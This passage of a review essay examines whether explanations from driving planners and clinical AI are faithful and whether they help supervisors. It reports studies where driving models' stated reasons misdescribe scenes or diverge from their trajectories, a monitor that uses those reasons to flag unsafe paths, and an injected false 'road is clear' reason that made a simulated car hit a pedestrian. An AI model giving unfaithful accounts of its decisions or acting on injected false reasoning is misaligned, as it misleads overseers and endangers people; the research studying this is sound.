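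Motzkus and Bernhard applied this to two planners, iPad and GTRS. Both planners predict a score for each of many candidate trajectories and choose the best. The researchers placed the autoencoder just before the scoring step. The score combines resemblance to the human driver's trajectory with rule-based penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, so imitation accounts for only part of what these planners learned.

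The most solid finding is that iPad's planner appears to ignore its rear camera. Removing the camera's image did not change the activity of the features, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the planner's prediction back to that camera. They suggest that planners can do well on the training data, recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark, without using the rear view. A buyer who saw a rear camera in the specification might reasonably assume that the planner accounts for vehicles approaching fast from behind. The finding does not depend on how anyone labeled the features, and a tester could get much the same evidence by blanking the camera and comparing the planned trajectories.

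The finding about traffic lights depends more on interpretation. GTRS predicts each part of the score separately, so the researchers could measure how much feature $i$ influences part $h$:

$$I_{h,i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|f_h(z_n) - f_h(z_n')\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of scenes, $z_n$ holds the feature strengths in scene $n$, and $z_n'$ is the same list with feature $i$ set to its average. $f_h$ is the planner's predicted score for part $h$. Features that responded to a car ahead influenced every part of the score, including the part for traffic-light compliance. Motzkus and Bernhard think the planner learned to associate a close car in front with a junction. If so, GTRS might misjudge a red light when the car ahead drives through it.

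However, queues form at red lights, so a feature that people label "car ahead" may also carry information about the light. Erasing the car from the image but leaving the light would help distinguish the car's effect on the feature from the light's. The calculation also used only the ten scenes in which each feature was strongest, so it is weak evidence of a feature's influence in ordinary traffic.

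The researchers then switched off three features in GTRS. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several parts of the score, and features 59 and 71 because they were influential and closely correlated with feature 177.

| Measure (higher is better) | GTRS with autoencoder | Three features switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Stays on drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
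| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeps a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeys traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original GTRS, without any autoencoder, scored 0.524, so the altered planner beat it too. That is encouraging for a change that needed no retraining, but it is limited evidence for the explanations. The researchers picked the three features for their influence on the score and did not report what they represent. The improvement shows that editing a network's internal signals can change its behaviour, but not that anyone understood those signals.

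The score also changes for reasons unrelated to what the features mean. The chosen autoencoder captured 99.5% of the variation in the signals, yet inserting it lowered the score from 0.524 to 0.496. A larger autoencoder scored 0.552 with no features switched off. The gain from switching off the three features shrinks from 0.096 to 0.041 when measured against the larger autoencoder's score.

The paper also doesn't state which data the researchers used to choose the features. If they used the same scenes to score the planner, the reported gain is probably too high, because there are about 2.8 million ways to choose three of 256 features, and some would improve the score by luck. Switching off three random features would have been a useful control, but the paper doesn't report one. Since progress fell by about 16%, a comparison with a planner that gave less weight to progress would also help.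 NAVSIM scores planned trajectories in recorded scenes, so the test didn't involve driving a car with these features switched off.

### Driving models that state their reasons

A *vision-language-action model* combines a driving policy with a language model and can output sentences as well as a trajectory. In 2023, the British company Wayve introduced LINGO-1, which comments on driving. Its successor, LINGO-2, introduced in 2024, also drives. Wayve said at the time that it still needed to measure how well LINGO-2's explanations matched its decisions.

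Before each trajectory, NVIDIA's Alpamayo models generate a short reason called a Chain of Causation, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes training labels that each state one driving decision and only the factors that motivated it. The labels are still guesses about another driver's reasons, because annotators and other AI models wrote them afterwards from recordings.

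The language part of Alpamayo learns to reproduce the labelled reason, and a separate decoder learns to reproduce the recorded driving. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the decoder draws on the language model's stored signals, which cover the camera images and the car's past motion as well as the reason. In symbols, the trajectory $a$ comes from

$$a \sim p(a \mid c, x)$$

where $c$ is the stated reason and $x$ is everything else. The trajectory can depend on $c$, but it does not have to. A pedestrian in the image could produce both the sentence and the braking, without the sentence having any effect on the brakes.

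The reasons a driving model gives often do not fit the scene or the model's trajectory. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 reasons from Alpamayo 1.5 and judged 50 of them unreliable. Most of these referred to something that the camera images did not support, such as a car "ahead in our lane" that was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the trajectory the model produced. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates may not apply to everyday driving.

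A mismatch between the stated reason and the trajectory can still be a useful warning. In the 100 cases with reliable reasons, 7 of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. The best automatic monitor in the study compared each trajectory with the stated reason and the lane map. It flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. Monitors that ignored the stated reasons caught at most 4 of the unsafe trajectories. Developers could therefore have grounds to keep the stated reasons even if they turn out not to be faithful explanations.

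### Changing the words

Researchers can test whether a stated reason affects the trajectory by changing the reason and keeping the images the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They deleted the reason, replaced it with meaningless tokens, or altered the decision in it, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Any change of wording can slightly affect a network's output, so they also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase.

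The table shows the average distance in metres that each edit moved the planned path. ORION's results come from a different set of driving scenes than the others.

| Model | Reason deleted | Meaningless tokens | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Another scene's reason | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
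| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

For ORION and AutoVLA, the presence of normal text mattered more than its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern, since it barely responded when the reason was missing but responded clearly when the reason was false. NVIDIA trained this version further with reinforcement learning, unlike the released Alpamayo-R1.

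Manalu and colleagues call the link between reason and action weak, because even the strongest edit to the stated reason moved Alpamayo 1.5's path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. That comparison is harsh, because a planner that loses its cameras may do almost anything, whereas nudging left instead of right should move the path by only a metre or so. Average distance also does not show whether the path moved in the direction the new words implied.

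In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber used the CARLA simulator to test how changing a model's stated reason affected its driving. They first replaced each reason with an identical copy, which changed nothing, so the editing procedure was not distorting the results. On an empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to travel 0.35 metres less over the next two seconds when the inserted reason mentioned a pedestrian, and 0.08 metres more when it called for acceleration. The effects accumulated once the model controlled the car. After 5.9 seconds of false reasons about a stopped car, it was 20 metres behind its normal position.

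ORION's response to text did not depend on the text's meaning. A braking reason taken from one of its own drives shortened the planned path by 0.44 metres on average, and the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43. The word "depicts", repeated over and over, shortened it by 0.85. Yet ORION's normal reasons agreed with its actions more often than Alpamayo's did, so someone who checked only for agreement would have picked ORION as the more truthful model.

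Both studies found that the meaning of the stated reason affected Alpamayo 1.5's path but had little effect on ORION's. The studies differ on how strong the effect on Alpamayo 1.5 is, perhaps because NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real roads and CARLA's artificial images are unfamiliar to it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their Alpamayo figures as upper limits. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found that Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed the same when they gave it reasons that contradicted one another, but they tested this on only one scene.

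Manalu and colleagues also report that Alpamayo 1.5 went to the side named in its explanation in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance, while AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202. The Alpamayo figure may be too low, because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended, apparently relative to the car's initial heading. In one of the scenes that Yu and colleagues examined, the stated reason was to nudge left, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right because the road curved. The car had moved left relative to its lane. Judging by endpoints would often give the wrong direction for small nudges on curved roads, though not for large turns at junctions.

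### Does a faithful reason have to steer the car?

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call a chain of reasoning faithful only if the action depends on it alone. Overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" would then make the car turn right whatever the cameras showed. Alpamayo could hardly meet this strict standard, since its decoder has its own access to the images.

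The strict standard also has a drawback. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian on the road and kept inserting the false reason that the road was clear into Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning. The model always stopped without the inserted text, but with it the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials near the kerb and in three of four in the middle. The text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The researchers conclude that designers face a trade-off, because a car that follows its stated reasons will also follow false ones.

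The trade-off is real if an explanation must control the action to be faithful. But an explanation can also be faithful by naming the right cause. A passenger who says the driver braked for a cyclist can be right without controlling the brakes, and an explanation that does not affect the car's trajectory could likewise correctly name what caused it. An explanation that does affect the trajectory could still be false about the road, as when Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in CARLA while its stated reasons mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there.

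Editing a model's stated reason can show how the model works, but testing whether a reason such as "slowing for the cyclist" is true requires removing the cyclist. Manalu and colleagues removed objects from the camera images in 425 cases across three models, and the new reasons never mentioned the missing object. The trajectories did not always follow the new reasons, but the researchers give only examples of this and don't report how often it happened.

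Training can make explanations look better without settling whether they are faithful. Foutter and colleagues built an automatic critic, Pinocchio, that checks whether the scene description, the justification and the trajectory fit together, and rewarded a driving model for passing. They point out that passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be faithful. More persuasively, when they edited images to create rare situations, the trained model responded to the changes 1.6 times as much as a leading existing model.

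### Reasons from clinical language models

Much less evidence exists on language models that recommend treatment. The closest work is by Katie Matton and colleagues, who in 2025 tested models' explanations of their answers to medical exam questions. They used a second language model to change one piece of clinical information at a time, measured how much each change affected the answer, and compared these effects with what the explanations presented as important. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

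Mahmud Omar and colleagues, also in 2025, gave nine language models emergency cases that differed only in details such as the patient's income, race or housing. The models' recommendations changed with these details, and they recommended advanced scans more often for patients labelled as wealthy. The study did not measure explanations, but if a patient's income partly led a model to recommend a scan, an explanation that cited only the symptoms would be incomplete.

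Neither study tested a policy cloned from hospital records. Such a policy could have the same structural problem as Alpamayo if its developers trained it on doctors' notes as well as their orders. It might learn to match both by writing "antibiotics for fever and raised white cells" because notes often contain that phrase, and ordering antibiotics because a doctor ordered them the day before.

### A test that a buyer or regulator could ask for

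The same test works for explanations given as heat maps, internal features or sentences. The tester writes down what the policy should do if the cause named in the explanation were different, makes that change, and compares the policy's new action with the prediction.

| Explanation | Change | Prediction if it is faithful | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slowing for the cyclist" | Remove the cyclist from every camera image | The car keeps its speed | Remove a parked bicycle of similar size |
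| Heat map on the lane markings | Move the markings half a metre | The planned path moves with them | Move an equally large patch of background |
| "Antibiotics because of fever" | Set the temperature to normal | An order becomes less likely | Change a measurement that the explanation leaves out |

The control matters because a policy may react to any disturbance. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) found that vision-language models changed their driving decisions about as often when researchers masked irrelevant objects as when they masked relevant ones. People changed their decisions only when relevant objects were masked. Without the control, the models' reaction to the masking of relevant objects would have looked like understanding.

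The edit also has to be clean and plausible. Manalu and colleagues chose software that removes an object's shadow and reflections along with the object, and discarded images where traces remained, such as the glow of a removed car's tail light. In medicine, changing a patient's temperature to normal while all other readings indicate severe infection might produce a case unlike any in the training data. Comparing pairs of real patients who differ mainly in temperature would avoid this problem, but they may also differ in other ways.

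An explanation can fail the test and still be partly right. If a car stops at a red light while a pedestrian is crossing, removing the pedestrian will not make it move, because the light alone is enough to stop it. The tester would have to remove each cause separately and then both together.

The number of cases depends on how much assurance the buyer wants. If the predictions hold in all of 59 randomly chosen cases, the buyer can be 95% confident that the explanations fail less than 5% of the time in situations like those tested. The supplier should not choose the cases or see them beforehand, since developers could train a model to pass on familiar ones. The first and third tests in the table do not require the network's weights, but the purchase contract would have to allow the buyer to run the policy on edited recordings.

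## Do explanations help the people who supervise a policy?

An explanation helps a supervisor if it leads to better decisions about when to trust the policy. It should help a safety driver slow the car before the planner fails, and help a doctor follow good dosing advice and reject bad advice. So far, the results for one experimental car are more encouraging than those for doctors.

### A planner that decides through named concepts

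The driving study comes from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional. Kenny and colleagues released a preprint in 2024, and *Nature* published the study in September 2026. They took the planner they had trained on 80 hours of human driving and replaced its last layer with a *Concept-Wrapper Network*, or CW-Net. In simplified form, the change is

$$a = f(h(o)) \quad \longrightarrow \quad a = g(c(h(o)))$$

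Here $o$ is the planner's input about the scene, $h(o)$ is the list of signals its earlier layers compute, and $a$ is the trajectory it chooses. The original last layer, $f$, chose the trajectory directly from those signals. In the new version, $c$ first turns the signals into a score for each named concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and a new last layer, $g$, chooses the trajectory from the scores.

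The researchers trained CW-Net to produce concept scores that matched labels and to choose the same trajectory as the original planner. They used 130 million labelled examples for the concept scores, according to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. CW-Net therefore imitates a planner that itself imitates people.

The car displays the concepts as it drives. Unlike a separately computed heat map, the concepts are part of the calculation that produces the trajectory, so the researchers call the explanations causally faithful. An engineer could check this by setting the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and seeing whether the planned stop disappears. But a black-box network still computes the scores, and the display doesn't show what in the scene raised them.

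The change seems to have reduced driving quality very little. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* a difference of less than 1% from leading planners. Tomov works at Motional and is one of the study's senior authors.

### Three stops on a test track

The researchers put CW-Net in a real car with a safety driver and studied three places where the car stopped.

Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu* describes a self-driving car that kept stopping near parked cars, close to an area where passengers get in and out. The display showed a raised score for "close to another vehicle", so the driver moved the car relative to the parked ones. The score fell and the car drove on. This supports the display's explanation, but moving the car also changed its view of everything else.

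The causal claim also does not hold in this case, because Kenny and colleagues ran the concept network alongside the original planner. The concepts described the planner's signals but did not affect its decision. Tomov's statement that the explanations are not "educated guesses generated after the fact" is true of the wrapped planner but not of this version.

In the second case, the car stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, and the car stopped there again. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle.

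Removing the cone refuted the driver's theory without any help from the display, but this test didn't give the driver a better theory. The driver could get one from the display, which showed that the planner was responding as if a car were standing ahead. The display did not show what about that spot caused the mistake, so the driver could expect another stop there but would have found it harder to predict where else the car might stop.

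In the third case, the car stopped for a cyclist each time, and the driver assumed that the planner had responded to the cyclist. But the cyclist concept stayed almost inactive. Follow-up analysis found that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car. The driver had already become more careful around the cyclist after noticing the display.

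This is the most important of the three cases because the car's behaviour gave the driver no reason to worry. An engineer could also have found the fault after the drive in a log of every emergency braking event, but the display warned the driver before the next approach.

The cases are weaker evidence of how often such a display would help. Tomov describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", and an explanation can reveal more faults in a planner that has more of them. Three episodes on a private track also can't show how common such faults are in a commercial robotaxi.

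### What people believed after seeing the concepts

Kenny and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 120 people, based on the track cases. They asked participants how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken belief about the car, such as that it had stopped because of the cone. Average agreement was 3.37 among people who saw the explanations and 5.46 in the control group, so the explanations considerably weakened the mistaken belief.

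Rejecting a wrong belief is easier than predicting what the car will do next. Someone who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" has an alternative to the cone theory, and will probably agree less with the cone theory whether or not the alternative is true. In a fourth case in the preprint, for example, the explanation swayed participants even though the displayed concept had not caused the car's behaviour. The researchers dropped the case when they found this out.

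People believed the display whether it was right or wrong, so its benefit depended almost entirely on its accuracy. The researchers could find the display's error by analysing the planner afterwards, but a driver cannot do that on the road.

The later online studies came closer to measuring what a supervisor needs. Participants predicted the car's behaviour in real situations from Las Vegas roads. MIT AeroAstro reports that the explanations significantly improved these predictions but does not give the size of the improvement. According to Centrum.cz, the participants included experts and ordinary people, and the explanations helped most when the car's behaviour contradicted their first intuition. A supervisor most needs help in those situations, but they may be rare on an ordinary journey.

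### Can a driver rely on the display?

The preprint reports a precision of 23% and a recall of 77% for the concepts. If a concept with those figures were present in 100 of 1,000 scenes, the display would show it in 77 of those 100 and miss it in 23. The display would also show it in about 258 scenes where it was absent, so roughly three out of four appearances would be false.

However, an explanation can be wrong about the road and still describe the planner correctly. There was no stopped vehicle near the cone, so the concept counted as an error when precision was calculated, but it was useful because the planner was making the same mistake. Low precision therefore doesn't show that the explanations are unfaithful.

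Low precision is still a problem for the driver. If the car brakes without cause in only a few of those 258 scenes, most of the false concepts aren't followed by needless braking, and a driver who has seen hundreds of them may stop looking. The driver wants to know how often the car goes on to do what a displayed concept suggests, and precision and recall don't measure that.

A missing concept is also hard to interpret. In the wrapped planner, a low cyclist score should mean that the cyclist has little influence on the trajectory. In the version that runs alongside the original planner, the concept network may simply have failed to recognise a cyclist that the planner took into account. The bicycle concept was also one of the less accurate ones, according to Centrum.cz. The follow-up analysis of the planned trajectory was therefore needed to establish that the planner was at fault.

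Even in the wrapped planner, a concept score can carry information that its name does not suggest. Suppose the cyclist score is 0.02 on a straight road and 0.04 on a bend, with no cyclist on either. A driver would read both scores as "no cyclist", but the last layer could learn to slow down at 0.04. The cyclist score would then affect the decision for a reason unrelated to cyclists. Researchers call this *concept leakage*. It is a particular risk here because the last layer has to reproduce the choices of a planner that had much more information than the named concepts contain.

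Finally, CW-Net explains the wrapped planner that contains it. This is the planner people need to understand if a company uses it to drive its cars. But if the company drives with the original planner and uses the wrapped one to explain it, the explanation depends on both planners reaching decisions in the same way. A performance difference of less than 1% cannot establish that, because policies that match on familiar scenes may act differently elsewhere.

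### Doctors' doses with and without an explanation

The closest medical experiments, from Imperial College London, concern the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy. It was trained by reinforcement learning, but a doctor who receives its advice faces much the same problem as one advised by an imitation-learned policy.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recruited 86 intensive-care doctors for *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023). Each doctor saw 16 patient cases on a computer and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's recommended doses, or those doses with a list of the features that most influenced the recommendation. The table shows how far average doses moved, in either direction, from those chosen for the same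 patients without the extra information.

| Extra information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, and adding the explanation made no clear difference. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 24 patient cases and the fluid changes varied widely between them. If the cases are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the explanation's effect runs from reducing the advice's influence by about 45 ml per hour to increasing it by about 35. This interval rules out a very large effect of this kind of explanation but not a moderate one.

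Doctors also spent little extra time on the explanations. They took an average of 79 seconds per case with the AI's doses alone and 83 seconds with the explanation added, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment measured how much the AI's advice influenced doctors' prescriptions, but not whether it improved them. Nobody knows the best dose for many sepsis patients, so moving towards the AI's dose might have made a prescription better or worse. Doctors' prescriptions became more varied when the AI recommended more than their usual doses, and more alike when it recommended less. Such policies may therefore reduce unwarranted variation only for some recommendations.

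Several doctors commented that the features in the explanations seemed physiologically implausible. Nagendran and colleagues treat this mainly as a problem of persuasion, since an AI may detect real patterns that doctors don't recognise. But if the explanation is faithful, an implausible feature might also be a shortcut such as the lactate order, in which case the doctor would be right to hesitate. A list of important features doesn't help the doctor tell a real pattern from a shortcut.

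### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive-care unit

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how doctors respond to bad advice. Nineteen intensive-care doctors treated a mannequin in a simulation suite, with a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter acting as the nurse. They chose doses, saw an AI recommendation that was either safe or unsafe, and could then change their doses. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

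The screen showed four explanations at once: how much better the AI rated its recommendation than the alternatives, the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death, the most influential features, and the most influential training examples. The hope was that doctors who saw strange advice would consult the explanations and discover what was wrong with it.

Participants' eyes came to rest on the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 in safe scenarios. For a single explanation, the averages were 94 and 75, but the sample was too small to show that this was a real increase. The paper attributes the extra attention "almost entirely" to the recommendation. That seems too strong, because four explanations with 19 extra looks each would account for 76 of the 258 extra looks, or nearly 30%.

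To measure how far the advice changed a dose, the researchers used

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{advised dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

If a doctor first chose 100 ml per hour, saw advice to give 500 and settled on 200, the advice would have an influence of 0.25. Influence was not strongly related to how often doctors looked at the screen or to their blink rate, a rough sign of concentration.

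The doctors mostly avoided unsafe vasopressor advice. Their final doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kg per minute, and from the safe ones by 0.04. For fluids, the average difference was 155 ml per hour for unsafe advice and 171 for safe advice, so the doctors' doses were about as close to one as to the other. Before they saw the AI's dose, their fluid choices already differed from the group average by 217 ml per hour, so this closeness doesn't show that they followed the unsafe advice.

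Doctors' ratings of explanations were a poor guide to how they used them. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations. They gave the training examples the lowest rating, 1.4, but looked at them more than at any other explanation, relative to the space each took up on the screen. In the earlier prescribing study, doctors' ratings also did not predict whether they followed advice that came with an explanation.

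The researchers invented the recommendations in this experiment and wrote explanations of realistic types to go with them. There was no real policy behind the explanations, so they could not reveal an actual fault the way the cyclist display did. The experiment tests whether doctors turn to explanations when advice looks wrong, but not what they would do with a faithful explanation of a real mistake.

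*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) used the same approach, with invented advice and the same four types of explanation. It defined unsafe advice as an extreme overdose or underdose, and reports that this could exaggerate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice in practice. Doctors can easily reject an extreme dose without an explanation, so an explanation would be most valuable when the dose looks reasonable but the policy chose it for a bad reason.

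### Biased advice that looked reasonable

A trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, came closer to that situation, although it concerned diagnosis. The researchers asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to judge why patients had acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from an ordinary model and from one with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map with each prediction.

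| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model's advice clearly hurt clinicians, who lost 11 points, but it is much less clear that the heat maps helped. They recovered about 2 of those points, and that improvement could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

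Nagendran and colleagues cite similar findings from other specialties. In a study of 50 general practitioners, only 10% rejected wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In another, explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor advice about psychiatric drugs. In a third experiment, outside medicine, explanations made people more likely to follow advice, and good and poor explanations had about the same effect.

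Newer studies still leave doubt about whether explanations help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from seeing the scans again, because the surgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

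### Trust in right and wrong advice

An explanation can make people more willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it. Whether this helps depends on how often the advice is right and how costly the mistakes are:

$$\Delta = q\,a\,G - (1-q)\,b\,L$$

Here $q$ is the share of advice that is right, $a$ is the increase in how often people accept right advice, and $b$ is the increase for wrong advice. $G$ is the benefit of accepting right advice, $L$ is the harm of accepting wrong advice, and $\Delta$ is the average effect of adding the explanation.

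Suppose that 95% of a policy's recommendations are right and an explanation makes doctors accept both right and wrong recommendations 10 percentage points more often. The explanation does more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 19 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. That is quite possible for a drug with a small average benefit and a dangerous overdose. If an explanation makes people reject wrong advice more often, $b$ is negative and both parts of the formula can improve.

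A study that includes only correct advice can estimate $a$ but not $b$. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports an improvement, but participants saw only correct advice, as the paper acknowledges. The same explanations might have made participants worse at catching errors.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) used a design that can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having an explanation at all. Clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then with the AI's dose, and then with an explanation added. In ten cases, the researchers made the explanation false by shuffling the features and their contributions, without telling the clinicians. If clinicians respond to false explanations as they do to true ones, they are not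 using the content to judge the advice.

Ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and the study's score combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A safety test would be better if it measured the two separately, because added confidence in a wrong dose is part of the danger. A larger study could also pair correct doses with false explanations and wrong doses with faithful ones. The second pairing matters most because it would show whether people can use a policy's real reasons to catch its mistakes.

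### A driver with seconds and a doctor with minutes

A driver who looks at an explanation display only when the car is about to hit someone has probably looked too late. At 30 mph, the car travels 27 metres during a two-second look, while a promptly reacting automatic system would need 19 metres to stop. On the track, the display helped by changing what the driver expected on the next approach.

Doctors usually have more time. The simulated scenarios took an average of 5.4 minutes, which is enough to read a short explanation and check it against the chart. The doctors made little measurable use of the extra time, which suggests that time pressure was not the main obstacle.

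A more likely difference is whether the supervisor can check the explanation. When the display indicated a stopped vehicle, the driver could look through the windscreen and see that there wasn't one. A doctor who reads that lactate was the third most important feature has no comparable check, because the policy can use lactate badly even when the recorded value is correct. An explanation such as "Recommending less vasopressor because lactate is high" would be easier to challenge, since most doctors would expect the opposite.

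The driver also had quick feedback. The car stopped again after the cone had gone, and it moved off when the driver repositioned it. Doctors in the prescribing study went from one case to the next without learning what happened to the patients, so they could not discover where the AI was unreliable. Even on a real ward, feedback would be slow, and it would be ambiguous because a patient may recover despite a bad dose or die after a good one.

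The safety driver has to decide alone, whereas doctors normally work with nurses, pharmacists and other doctors who may question an odd prescription. The simulation left out most of this teamwork, a limitation that Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge. A team could catch more unsafe advice than a single doctor, or less if everyone sees the same convincing explanation and assumes that someone else has checked it.

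Passengers may see an explanation without being able to do much about it. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, studied passengers in a driving simulator and found that they became more anxious when specific explanations revealed that the car had misidentified things around it. Their anxiety was reasonable, because the car was making mistakes. A company that judged its explanations by how safe passengers felt would have a reason to make them vaguer, which would hide mistakes that a safety driver needs to see.

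## What must be explained to regulators, investigators and courts?

Someone harmed by a treatment policy or a self-driving car may want to know why it acted as it did, but the law often requires other information. Some rules do require a *reason*, an account of what led to the policy's action. Others require a *record* of the policy's inputs and actions, or a *result*, such as its crash rate or its patients' survival. If a car runs a red light, the record might show that its software classified the light as red and planned to continue anyway. The result might be one such failure in every 100,000 junctions. A company could supply both without knowing why the car planned to continue.

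| Stage | Treatment software | Driving systems |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | US: a basis that clinicians can review, or else a federal review based largely on results. EU: clinical results and technical documents | EU, UN and UK: test results and a safety case. US: no prior approval for cars with ordinary controls |
| Supervision in use | EU, from August 2028: information that helps users interpret outputs | Warnings, and signs of what the car will do next |
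| Reconstruction after harm | Logs and incident reports | Crash recorders and incident reports; in an investigation, also the company's account of the cause |
| Liability | EU: proof of a defect, which courts can sometimes presume | The same in the EU; in Britain, the insurer pays first |

### Approval before use

American law gives developers of treatment software an incentive to let clinicians check its recommendations. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information such as a patient's record, and it must support a health professional's decisions. Fourth, the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them (statutory text as reproduced by the law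 firm Hooper Lundy).

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed how it interprets these criteria in January 2026. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is guidance and does not bind courts, but developers have good reason to follow it. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the revision as part of a move towards lighter regulation that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. For example, software that previously had to offer a list of recommendations may now give a single one where only one is clinically appropriate.

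The FDA still considers whether software is meant for time-critical use, which is important for intensive care. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) explains that such use now counts against a finding that doctors can independently review the software's advice, but that the agency has not defined "time-critical". The FDA also considers how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. Vasopressor advice for a patient in septic shock would almost certainly be time-critical. A policy that gave it would probably be a medical device even if its rule were very short, because the doctor would have too little time to check it.

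It is less clear how much a developer has to disclose about slower decisions. A National Law Review summary lists plain-language descriptions of the inputs, methods, data sources, validation and limitations, along with patient-specific information. The developer of an antibiotics policy could disclose the seven measurements, the earlier prescriptions, the hospital database and the ranking score, and still leave a doctor unaware that the policy mostly repeats yesterday's order. The doctor then could not review the basis of today's recommendation in any ordinary sense.

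Software that fails the test can still reach the market, but as a device, which usually has to go through FDA review. The FDA has authorised many neural networks for reading medical images on evidence of how well they perform. American law therefore requires explanations mainly from developers who want to avoid that review.

The EU offers no such exemption for software that clinicians can check. Under Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), software that informs treatment decisions is at least a class IIa device, and class III if a bad decision could cause death. An independent body must assess these devices before they go on sale. Manufacturers must provide clinical evidence of safety and performance, but the regulation does not require a decision rule that people can read.

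The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) adds to these requirements. Article 6 classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an independent assessment, and manufacturers can show compliance with both laws in that assessment. The duties for high-risk systems include logging, accuracy, transparency and human oversight. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed treating medical devices as the Act treats cars, which would remove most of the Act's direct effect on them.

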